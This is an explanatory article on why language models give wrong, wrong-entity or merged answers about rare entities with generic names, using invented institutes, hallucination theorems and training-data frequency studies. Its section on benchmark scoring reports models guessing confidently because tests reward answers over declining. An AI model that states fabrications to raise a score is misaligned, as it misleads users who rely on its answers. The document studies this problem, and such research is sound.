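# How language models answer questions about rare entities with generic names

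## Rare entities, generic names and the ways an answer can go wrong

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. People use chatbots built on such models to look up facts about particular persons, organisations, places, works, products and events. An entity is anything of this kind that a name can refer to. Answers are less dependable when the entity is rare, meaning that the model's training text contains few documents about it, or when its name is generic, meaning that many entities share it or that it consists of common descriptive words. Small institutes, minor researchers and little-used software tools often have both problems, which makes it easy to blame one for an error the other caused.

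### How a model acquires facts

A developer first trains a model on the pretraining data, which can contain trillions of words of text. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The training procedure compares these with the word that actually follows, then very slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that word more probable. The statements in the text aren't labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text gives the model only examples of fluent language.

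Facts end up in the weights as a by-product of training. What a model knows about France is the accumulated effect of every passage about France, not an entry that an engineer could open and read. A fact that appears on only a dozen pages has much less effect on the weights. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of work on infrequent facts, describes the expected adjustment for a fact as proportional to its frequency in the training text, and adds that later adjustments from more common material can overwrite it. For a rare fact, a generic guess may even be the better prediction. The survey gives the example of a model that assumes anyone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

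Reasoning cannot supply a founding year that the model hasn't stored. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) calculates how much information it takes to specify one. A year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, so specifying it takes log₂ 500, or roughly 9 bits. Grammar compresses well because one rule covers many sentences, but an institute's founding year can't be derived from anything else, so the model can only guess if its weights don't hold those 9 bits.

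Further training, called post-training, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. On obscure subjects, it encourages both guessing and hedging. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article, that most tests reward guessing because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Badhe and colleagues describe an opposing pressure to hedge on obscure questions to avoid the penalty for a mistake. A model may therefore decline to answer even though its weights contain the fact.

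All this concerns recall from memory, where the model answers from its weights alone. In retrieval, a search system finds documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This can supply missing text, but it helps much less when a name is unclear. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a web search for "When is ACL 2024?", which returns one page about the Austin City Limits music festival and another about a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Both pages are accurate, but the model still has to avoid mixing up the two events.

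### Too little text, too many claimants

This example compares two small institutes, and everything in it is invented. The Institute for Soil and Water Research has nine staff in the town of Harrowmere, where the hydrologist Ilse Brandvold founded it in 2011. The Tavrinmoor Institute is the same size and age and does the same sort of work. About a dozen web pages discuss each. No other organisation is called the Tavrinmoor Institute, but a large state laboratory abroad has also been called the Institute for Soil and Water Research since the agronomist Paul Okerlund founded it in 1962, and nearly 1,200 pages discuss the laboratory. A real organisation may well use that name too, because it is so generic.

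The two small institutes are equally rare. They differ in how well the name picks out its bearer, and this can be put in numbers. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measure the ambiguity of a name by the entropy of its uses:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the name's uses that refer to entity i. A name that refers to only one entity scores zero, and the score rises as the uses spread more evenly. "Oxford" scores high because writers use it about as often for the university as for the place.

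However, entropy describes the name as a whole, so it can mislead for a rare bearer. Suppose the Harrowmere institute accounts for 1 per cent of the uses of its name and the state laboratory for the other 99. The entropy is then about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. By this measure the name is nearly unambiguous, since guessing the laboratory would almost always be right, but that guess would be wrong every time somebody meant Harrowmere. For the institute, a more useful measure is its own share of the name's uses, which is 1 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for Tavrinmoor.

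Names can also be ambiguous when there is plenty of text about the entities they refer to. A renowned computer scientist, a famous basketball player and a famous actor are all named Michael Jordan, as Vasilyev, Altun and colleagues (2021) note in *Namesakes*, their collection of ambiguous names from Wikipedia and the news.

A shared name is an ordinary proper name with several bearers, or namesakes, such as Wei Zhang. Wikipedia has more than 20 entities under "Michael Jackson", and its disambiguation pages, which list the bearers of a name, sometimes run to hundreds of entries. Acronyms can also be shared, as can the names of research systems, which authors increasingly reuse across papers. Because the bearers are separate individuals, a short description usually tells them apart. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, attach one to every question they ask. For example,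 they describe one Wei Zhang as a professor of mathematics at MIT who works on partial differential equations.

A descriptive name is made up of words for what the entity is or does. Jung and Gonen (2026) observe in *PhantomBench* that names often combine a recurring pattern, such as "International Music Competition", with a more specific item, such as "Geneva". The Harrowmere institute's name has the recurring pattern but no specific item, so its words turn up in passages that aren't about any institute, such as a sentence on the need for soil and water research. Writers also shorten the name, translate it and change its word order, so one entity appears under many forms, which Sakata and colleagues call variability.

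An extra description may not help much if it only repeats the name. "The Institute for Soil and Water Research, which studies soil and water" is no clearer than the name alone, but adding a town or founding year would help. Li added details such as a country, region or year to questions about places and institutions, because a question about when Putnam was founded has no single answer until somebody says which Putnam. A generic name can also be both descriptive and shared. "Madonna and Child" describes what is in the picture, so many pictures have that title.

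### Five responses to one question

Suppose someone asks a model who founded the Institute for Soil and Water Research and when. They mean the Harrowmere institute, and they supply no documents.

| Type of response | What the model might write | How it relates to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Ilse Brandvold founded it in 2011. | True of the Harrowmere institute |
| Declining | I don't recognise an institute of that name. | Makes no claim about any institute |
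| Fabrication | The geologist Henrik Aldous founded it in 1987. | True of no institute with the name |
| Wrong-entity answer | Paul Okerlund founded it in 1962. | True of the state laboratory |
| Merged answer | Ilse Brandvold founded it in 1962. | Founder from one institute, year from the other |

Fabricated answers can be very specific. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title and year, and the universities they named were Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT. None searched the web, and none gave the right title or year.

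Most tests use fewer categories than the table does. OpenAI distinguishes accurate responses, errors and abstentions (called declining here), and Li grades most questions the same way. A grader whose answer key contains only "Brandvold, 2011" will mark the last three rows of the table as errors without distinguishing between them. To tell a fabrication from a wrong-entity answer, somebody has to find out whether a Paul Okerlund ever founded an institute of that name, and few answer keys include that information.

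The word "hallucination", common in this literature, has more than one definition. OpenAI applies it to any confident answer that is untrue, which includes all three kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues mention another common definition, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. By that definition, the Okerlund answer might not be a hallucination, since the training data may well contain it.

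Whether the Okerlund answer is an error also depends on which institute the person asking has in mind. Nothing in the question points to Harrowmere. If the question had included that word, the same answer would be plainly wrong. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a study of historical figures whose names recur across languages, points out that a matching name is evidence of identity but not proof, and that comparing spellings more closely can't distinguish two people with exactly the same name. A careful model might list both founders or ask which institute the person means. Lee and colleagues, who study answers from documents, call an answer "complete" only if it pairs every bearer of the name in the documents with the right fact. They concede, though, that when one bearer is much more likely than the others, answering for that one can be more useful than declining.

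Even a correct answer may be a guess. Asked what the Harrowmere institute does, a model could correctly say that it studies soil and water without having learned anything about the institute. It could not guess the answer this way for Tavrinmoor. To exclude such guesses, Li and Shi count a response as recognition only when it contains a specific fact that is true of this exact entity, that the model could not easily guess, and that does not follow from the description in the question. A fluent biography of the wrong Wei Zhang therefore scores zero, the same as declining to answer.

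Fabrication suggests that text about the entity is missing, and a wrong-entity answer suggests that many entities share the name, but these are only reasonable first guesses about any one response. A model might also invent a founder for a name with a hundred bearers, or give Tavrinmoor the history of a place whose name only sounds similar.

### Estimating how much text exists

Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, so researchers usually cannot count how often an entity appears in it. They measure rarity by the entity's popularity instead, as a proxy for the amount of text about it.

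Wikipedia page views are the usual choice. They are public, and each article has its own count, so namesakes mostly stay separate. But they measure how much people read about an entity, rather than how much people wrote about it, which is the quantity of interest. The counts go back only to July 2015, and they keep changing after a model's training data ends. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, use page views only up to the end of 2024 to match the data behind the models they study, and give Greenland as an example of a subject that can become far more popular afterwards. The two invented institutes have no Wikipedia article, so they have no page views to count.

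Another measure is the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity. It reflects breadth, but a stub in each of forty languages adds very little English text. Some researchers count an entity's connections in a database of facts, or combine several statistics, as *KGHaluBench* (2026) does with page views, links, article length, database identifiers and the number of recorded facts. Such measures can disagree widely. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) lists entities, including the broadcaster ESPN and Dell Technologies, that are the target of at least 15 relations in its fact database but occur only once in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

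Citations are the obvious way to estimate how much text there is about an academic. But a citation may add the person's name only to a reference list, and a tutorial that explains their work at length doesn't raise the count. Citation records also get mixed up between people who share a name. Li checked several computer scientists with high citation totals but little recognition from models, and found that some of the totals in OpenAlex, a bibliographic database, belonged to people of the same name in chemistry, atmospheric science or medicine. Anyone who used those totals without checking them would have concluded that models overlook well-documented people.

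If the pretraining data is public, researchers can search it for the name. Mozafari and colleagues did this across the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) behind the open OLMo models. They also searched for alternative names, except ambiguous ones such as "us" for the United States. This gets much closer to what the model trained on. However, a string search adds the state laboratory's pages to Harrowmere's total and misses passages that say only "the institute".

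*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the documents tied to an entity. It identifies them using Wikipedia's hyperlinks, software that matches names to entries in Wikidata, a public database of entities, and software that works out what a phrase like "the team" refers to. "Buffalo" can then count towards the football team in one sentence and the city in the next. The method is expensive, and its software makes mistakes. It also covers only Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens) and can't produce a count for an institute without a Wikidata entry.

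Even a perfect count of the documents that mention an entity would overstate how many give a particular fact about it. A page that thanks the Harrowmere institute for sponsoring a conference mentions the institute without naming its founder. Li uses the term "effective mention frequency" for the quantity that matters, which is the number of training documents that state the particular fact in retrievable form and attach it to the right name. Of the dozen pages that mention Harrowmere, perhaps two give the founding year. Nobody observes effective mention frequency directly, and all the measures above are attempts to estimate it.

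### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use mathematical arguments to derive how often a model must err, given assumptions about its text and training. The results apply to every model that meets the assumptions, but whether real chatbots meet them is disputed. For the few models whose training data is open, researchers can count how often the text mentions each entity and show that accuracy rises with the number of mentions. These counts cannot rule out that rare entities differ from common ones in some other way that affects accuracy. To address this, researchers train models on text in which they control how often a fact appears or how many entities share a name. Such experiments can establish a cause, though usually in small models trained on artificial text.

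Tests of released models on real names are the most similar to what users encounter, but the training data is generally secret, so it is hard to say why an answer failed. Invented names avoid part of this problem because any specific claim about an entity that does not exist is a fabrication, which researchers can identify without an answer key. Some researchers measure the model's numerical activity as it processes a name, which can reveal a difference between familiar and unfamiliar names even when the replies sound equally confident. Experiments with retrieval come closest to directly separating the effects of too little text from those of a confusing name. Giving the model the right page about Harrowmere removes the shortage of text. If researchers then add the state laboratory's page, any new confusion comes from the name.

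## Mathematical arguments that facts seen once will be fabricated

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a model trained only on true statements must still fabricate at a minimum rate, which is roughly the share of its training facts that appear exactly once. The fabrications in the proof concern facts the model never saw, not the facts it saw once. The once-seen facts matter because their share indicates roughly how much is missing from the training data.

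### Calibrated models and arbitrary facts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. This doesn't make her a good forecaster, since someone who quotes the annual average every morning is calibrated too. Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements that a language model generates with the same probability, and call the model calibrated if the statements in each group appear in real text, on average, with that probability. They use statements rather than words because even old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two and mostly produce gibberish, are calibrated word by word.

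OpenAI's 2025 paper gives a simple reason to expect pretraining to produce calibrated models. Suppose a model gives too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely. Scaling all those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions. If the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment, training should leave it close to calibrated, at least in this limited sense.

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts. Examples are a person's birthday, what they ate for lunch last Tuesday, and the founding year of the invented Tavrinmoor Institute. The theorem doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 17 being less than 252,395, because a model can learn the rule without seeing that pair of numbers.

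### Estimating what the training data leaves out

The proof relies on a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item drawn will not already be in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the size of the sample.

Suppose a toy corpus has 20 documents, each giving the founding year of one institute. Eight are about a large state laboratory, four about a second institute and two about a third. The other six are each about a different institute that appears nowhere else, so the estimate is 6/20, or 30 per cent.

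This works because, if we remove each of the 20 documents in turn, the other 19 lack its fact in six cases. A twentieth document would therefore have added a new fact 30 per cent of the time, and the twenty-first should do so about as often. This estimate of the missing mass divides the six facts that appear once by the 20 documents, not by the nine distinct facts, which would give 67 per cent.

About 30 per cent of the output of a calibrated model trained on this corpus should therefore be statements of founding years that don't appear in the corpus, because the same is true of real text. But the corpus doesn't show which of the unseen statements are true. If an unseen institute's founding year could be any of 500, about one such statement in 500 will be right by luck, and nearly all of the 30 per cent will be fabricated.

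With 99 per cent probability, Kalai and Vempala's bound for n documents is:

fabrication rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last term is small for a large corpus, at 0.7 percentage points for a million documents, but the third term can be large. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. A once-seen share of 20 per cent then gives a minimum below zero, which is no constraint. The bound is useful for facts such as what someone ate for lunch, where the false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber the true ones.

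Collecting more text may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant fraction of the items appears only once, no matter how large the collection grows.

They also show that nobody could prove a much higher minimum fabrication rate. They describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every training fact and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. It fabricates at a rate no higher than the share of training facts that appear only once, and it never gets those facts wrong.

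The Harrowmere institute's founding year appears on perhaps two pages, so the theorem gives no reason why a model should get it wrong. A model with perfect memory would know it. Kalai and Vempala discuss a similar puzzle with academic references. Authors publicise their work, so most references should appear several times, yet models became notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may lack the capacity to store so many details. Failing to retain a fact after a few exposures is a separate problem, which researchers study by comparing how often facts appear in the training data with how well models recall them.

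### Adding questions and the option of declining

In Kalai and Vempala's setting, the model generates statements unprompted. OpenAI's 2025 paper extends the argument to questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

The proof compares generating answers with sorting them. It starts with a set of responses, half of them valid and half random errors, and uses the model's own probabilities to sort the valid ones from the errors. The model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which this procedure missorts responses. For a birthday that the training data doesn't contain, sorting is no better than chance, because the answer can't have influenced training and so can be treated as drawn at random after training has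 finished. The missorting rate for these birthdays is therefore one half, and doubling it implies that the model errs on essentially all of those it tries to answer.

The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. If E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ is the miscalibration, then with 99 per cent probability:

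error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, the second term is now 2/364, or about half a percentage point, compared with 82 points in the earlier bound. With 100 million training examples, perfect calibration and Kalai and colleagues' hypothetical singleton rate of 20 per cent, the minimum error rate is about 18 per cent. They also give an upper limit of about 20.1 per cent for the error rate of the best calibrated algorithm in this case, so the two limits are only about two percentage points apart.

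Including plenty of "I don't know" in the training data does not solve the problem of fabrication, as an algorithm in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows. The algorithm learns how often text leaves a question unanswered. If that is 40 per cent of the time, it declines 40 per cent of the time on unseen birthdays and guesses on the rest. It has learned how often to decline without connecting declining to missing information.

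For example, Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

### When answering pays

Assistant training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or declining. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by answering and zero by declining, so even an unlikely guess raises its expected score.

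Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The average score from answering is:

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

This is above zero exactly when p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t, and the tester can set that threshold by choosing the penalty. The table shows this calculation for a model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer.

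| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the *Nature* version.

Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and the tenth gave very little. This scoring can have a large effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions, and got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the instructions told both models that only correct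 answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8 per cent right and 76.7 per cent wrong. Answering another 62 per cent of the questions had raised its accuracy by only about 6 points.

The researchers also had four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but also reduced accuracy. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change, even though Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 with a penalty of one point per error.

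The algebra correctly shows which behaviour earns the highest score, and the experiment shows that accuracy can count against a useful safeguard, but neither measures how much of the guessing in chatbots comes from developers trying to raise those scores. GPT-5-mini was released even though it declined 63 per cent of the questions, so developers can evidently resist that pressure. Stating the penalty in the instructions isn't enough to stop the guessing. When the instructions announced penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models still answered so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question.

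### Which assumptions matter most

Kalai and Vempala make several simplifying assumptions, including at most one fact per document and no false statements in the training data. False statements would probably increase fabrication, but they concede that having many facts in one document could reduce it. The Good-Turing estimate also requires independent documents, and web pages are not independent. If five sites copy one page about Tavrinmoor, its founding year no longer counts as a fact seen once, though the model learns nothing about any other institute from the copies.

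The most important assumption about the facts is regularity, which means that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. But real names and contexts often provide clues. The Harrowmere institute's name indicates its field, and the language of the question may suggest the institute's country. Kalai and Vempala allow for some variation in these probabilities, but the bound weakens as the unseen facts become more predictable.

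Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under strict regularity a model can say almost nothing that is both new and true. They add a middle group of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Among the candidates that the model states, the expected ratio of truths to falsehoods then lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model is expected to produce one truth for each falsehood. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more once-seen facts made more correct discoveries, so the same missing mass can lead to both discoveries and fabrications. A small institute's field of study may belong in this middle group, but its founding year usually doesn't.

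Whether the theorem applies to chatbots depends on how well calibrated they are. The theorem subtracts a model's miscalibration from the minimum fabrication rate, so a sufficiently miscalibrated model doesn't have to fabricate at all. OpenAI's paper gives the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In the birthday example above, a model that made no errors would need a miscalibration of at least 18 points. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated".

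In the theorem, "calibrated" means that a model's output mirrors the frequencies of statements in text. The result sounds odd because people also use the word to praise a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy. A chatbot that declines to answer whenever it lacks the fact is not calibrated in the theorem's sense, even though it is entirely candid about what it knows. OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration worsened during assistant training, but it measured this with multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their version of calibration takes too much computation to measure for many models. The theorem therefore explains well why pretraining leaves a tendency to fabricate, but it can't predict the fabrication rate of a finished chatbot.

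### Fabrication without calibration

A model can't avoid fabricating just by being miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler property. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and its innovation rate is the total probability it gives them. Since all the training statements are true in this framework, a model that fabricates must be innovating. They prove that the reverse is nearly always true as well, and call this result an "almost characterization" of hallucination. If there are at most K true statements and U unseen ones, an innovating model also fabricates with probability at least 1 − K/U.

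The fabrication rate closely follows the innovation rate. If K/U is one in a million, at least 99.99 per cent of the innovation is fabrication, with 99 per cent probability. Unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, this result doesn't weaken as the corpus grows, so more data doesn't reduce fabrication if the model keeps innovating at the same rate. A model can avoid fabricating by answering "I don't know", provided that the phrase is in its training data, because repeating it isn't innovation.

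Part of this result comes from the definitions. Das and Srivastava keep the regularity assumption and count a statement as true only if it belongs to the source of the training text, so a new statement is almost certain to count as false, however the model produced it. Their experiments also used much simpler models than modern chatbots. These models predict each word from the few before it, chaining together fragments of their training text. They were trained on records sampled from 10,000 made-up biographies, and every new record they produced was false, presumably because it combined details from several people. In a second test, on customer reviews, judges decided only whether a generated text could pass as a review, not whether it was true.

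### The limit that a shared name sets

All these theorems assume that the wording of a question determines which answers are valid. OpenAI's paper includes an example where this assumption fails, in which a person asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Such errors depend on context outside the question, and the paper leaves them for future work.

The following derivation for shared names does not come from any of these papers. Suppose several entities share a name and people ask exactly the same question about them, with no other context. Let qᵢ be the share of askers who mean entity i, and let rᵢ be the probability that the model answers for entity i. Assume that the correct answers all differ and that the model remembers every one of them. Its accuracy is then:

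q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … ≤ the largest qᵢ

The inequality holds because the rᵢ add up to at most 1, so the accuracy is at most a weighted average of the shares. The model reaches the limit by always answering for the entity that the most askers mean.

Suppose 100 people ask who founded the Institute for Soil and Water Research. Seventy mean the state laboratory, 25 mean the Harrowmere institute and five mean a third institute. A model that always names Paul Okerlund, the laboratory's founder, is right 70 times. No model that names one founder per answer can do better on average. If the training text had the same proportions, a calibrated model might instead name Okerlund 70 per cent of the time and the other two founders 25 and 5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would then fall to 0.7² + 0.25² + 0.05², or 55.5 per cent.

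These errors can occur without any gap in the training data. If all three founders appeared in thousands of documents, the singleton rate would be zero, but 30 people would still get a wrong-entity answer. The limit can be far lower in a test that gives each entity equal weight. If a test asked for the birth dates of 20 people called Michael Jackson, all born on different dates, and gave only the name each time, a model giving one date per question could get at most 5 per cent right on average.

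The limit disappears if the model asks which institute the person means, or if the question mentions Harrowmere. It also rises when several entities have the same answer, because the shares of askers who mean each one are added. The threshold rule still applies, so if 70 per cent of askers mean the laboratory, naming Okerlund scores better on average than abstaining at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75, even though no facts are missing from the model.

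Imperfect memory lowers the limit further. If the model recalls the right fact about entity i with probability mᵢ, and a mistake about one entity never happens to be right for another, its accuracy can't exceed the largest value of qᵢmᵢ. With 90 per cent recall for the laboratory and 20 per cent for Harrowmere, the limit is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, and the model reaches it by always answering about the laboratory. The 25 people who mean Harrowmere then get no right answers. If they added the town's name to their question, they would get the right answer 20 per cent of the time. Adding more text about Harrowmere to the training data might instead lead the model to name its founder, Ilse Brandvold, but then the 70 people asking about the laboratory would get the wrong answer.

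## Counting mentions in training data and comparing them with recall

Language models usually need many exposures to a fact before they can recall it. Researchers estimate how many by counting how often facts appear in training text and testing whether the model recalls them. Recall nearly always improves with the count, but the count can be badly wrong when a name is generic.

### Documents that contain both question and answer

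Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the first large studies of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They started from questions with known answers, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" (Florence). They ran entity-linking software, which matches names to database entries, over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining data. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, because a document that mentions both Dante and Florence often says he was born there.

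Accuracy rose with the number of training documents that contained both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when 10 documents contained both, and more than 55 per cent when 10,000 did.

Even these counts overstate how often the text gives the fact. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

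Counting the documents that mention Dante, with or without Florence, produced a similar trend overall. But the trend disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. For a rare fact, frequent mentions of the entity in other contexts apparently don't help much.

Questions about rare facts are not harder to understand, so that doesn't explain why models get more of them wrong. Kandpal and colleagues checked how well people answered some of the questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and people did best on the rarest facts. The facts might still be harder to memorise, which this comparison can't test because people could look at the text.

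The study also leaves out the rarest cases. The researchers discarded any question for which the software found no entity or no relevant documents, because they thought a linking error was the likely cause. This would also have excluded a question about an institute with no database entry.

### Page views as a cheaper measure

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured an entity's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, which avoided the work of entity linking. They wrote PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and tested ten models on it. The best GPT-3 model answered about 35 per cent correctly from memory. The correlation between the logarithm of an entity's page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for this model, but only about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a much smaller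 model. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in correctness, so popularity alone is a poor guide to whether any single answer is correct.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. Models did well on questions about which country something is in, and popularity made little difference. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to guessing, because a name often indicates the country. When asked for an object's colour, models often gave a common one such as red. Authors, directors and occupations are harder to guess. On those questions, the larger models were less accurate, and their accuracy depended more on popularity.

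### What larger models changed

On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion weights got 15 and 16 per cent right, and GPT-3 got 19 per cent. Nearly all the improvement from larger models came on questions about popular entities.

Kandpal and colleagues, however, found that larger models did better on rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of its size. The two studies may disagree because they used different questions. Mallen and colleagues point out that the usual question sets mostly concern popular entities, so even the rare facts in those sets may be about fairly well-known subjects.

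Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match human accuracy on these questions. That is over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵, a thousand times fewer, as the size needed for competitive accuracy. Both numbers assume that only size changes, but developers have also changed the data and the training methods, so neither is a useful forecast for current models.

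Gottesman and colleagues isolated the effect of model size by training models of 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion weights on the same annotated Wikipedia text. The larger models were better at recalling facts whose two entities appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better at recalling rarer ones. All three models are very small by current standards, so the result may not hold for large ones.

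Adding more web text may not fill the gaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared five separately assembled text collections, and the rank correlations between their document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that was rare in one collection was usually rare in the others.

### Following facts through training

Developers of open models sometimes publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used checkpoints of OLMo-7B to track its recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". After 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of recall was 0.93.

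That is far higher than PopQA's 0.4, but the two figures aren't comparable. A model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so a probability of recall has to be an average over a group of facts, and averaging hides the exceptions. Liu and colleagues also tested how well frequency predicts recall of individual facts, using a rule that predicts recall whenever the count reaches a threshold. The best threshold for English was 108 documents, and the rule was right for 82 per cent of the facts. But the model recalled roughly 80 per cent of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been right almost as often.

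The best threshold also varied between languages, from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts that fell below the threshold. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned such facts mostly from English text, especially facts involving names. Shared spellings also complicate the counts. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a string search can't separate English documents from French ones and gives both languages the same total.

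In Gottesman and colleagues' annotated Wikipedia text, the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer predicted PopQA accuracy better than page views did. But frequency alone did not determine which facts their largest model learned and kept. Between checkpoints, it learned 8 per cent of the facts it had just seen one to ten times, and forgot 5.2 per cent of those it had seen more than 1,000 times. This may be partly because of how the text refers to the entities. Among very frequent facts, the ones the model got right had more often appeared with both entities named, rather than referred to as "he" or "the 47th president".

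### Asking about the same fact from either end

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He et al., 2025) uses facts that hold in both directions, such as two people being siblings, to compare questions that start from a well-documented entity with questions that start from an obscure one. The researchers counted names in Dolma, the 11-terabyte text collection used to train the OLMo models, and chose pairs in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other no more than 1,000 times.

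A 13-billion-parameter OLMo model confirmed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. The order of the names mattered most for marriages. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered "yes" for 70.9 per cent of 1,005 couples when the question began with the famous spouse, but for only 45.0 per cent when it began with the obscure one. The gap disappeared when both people were famous. For places that share a border, the order made almost no difference.

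This design has an advantage over the others because both questions involve the same two entities and the same fact. But all the statements were true, so a model that is just more likely to say "yes" when a question opens with a famous name would produce the same pattern. The test was also generous, since He and colleagues tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names and gave credit if any worked.

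People asking about an obscure institute usually start from its name, which is the harder direction in these tests.

### Phrase counts as a warning sign

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether phrase counts in training data could identify wrong answers. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models, then looked up short sequences of tokens from each question and answer.

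The counts only weakly predicted whether an answer was correct. The researchers scored answers to trivia questions by how often phrases in the question appeared in the training data. A correct answer scored higher than a wrong one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The probability the model gave its answer was a better predictor, and combining the two helped a little. On the trivia questions, the combination raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent. On a second set of questions, accuracy rose from 59 to 73 per cent, but those results varied widely between runs, and a simple cut-off on the model's probabilities reached 64 per cent without the counts.

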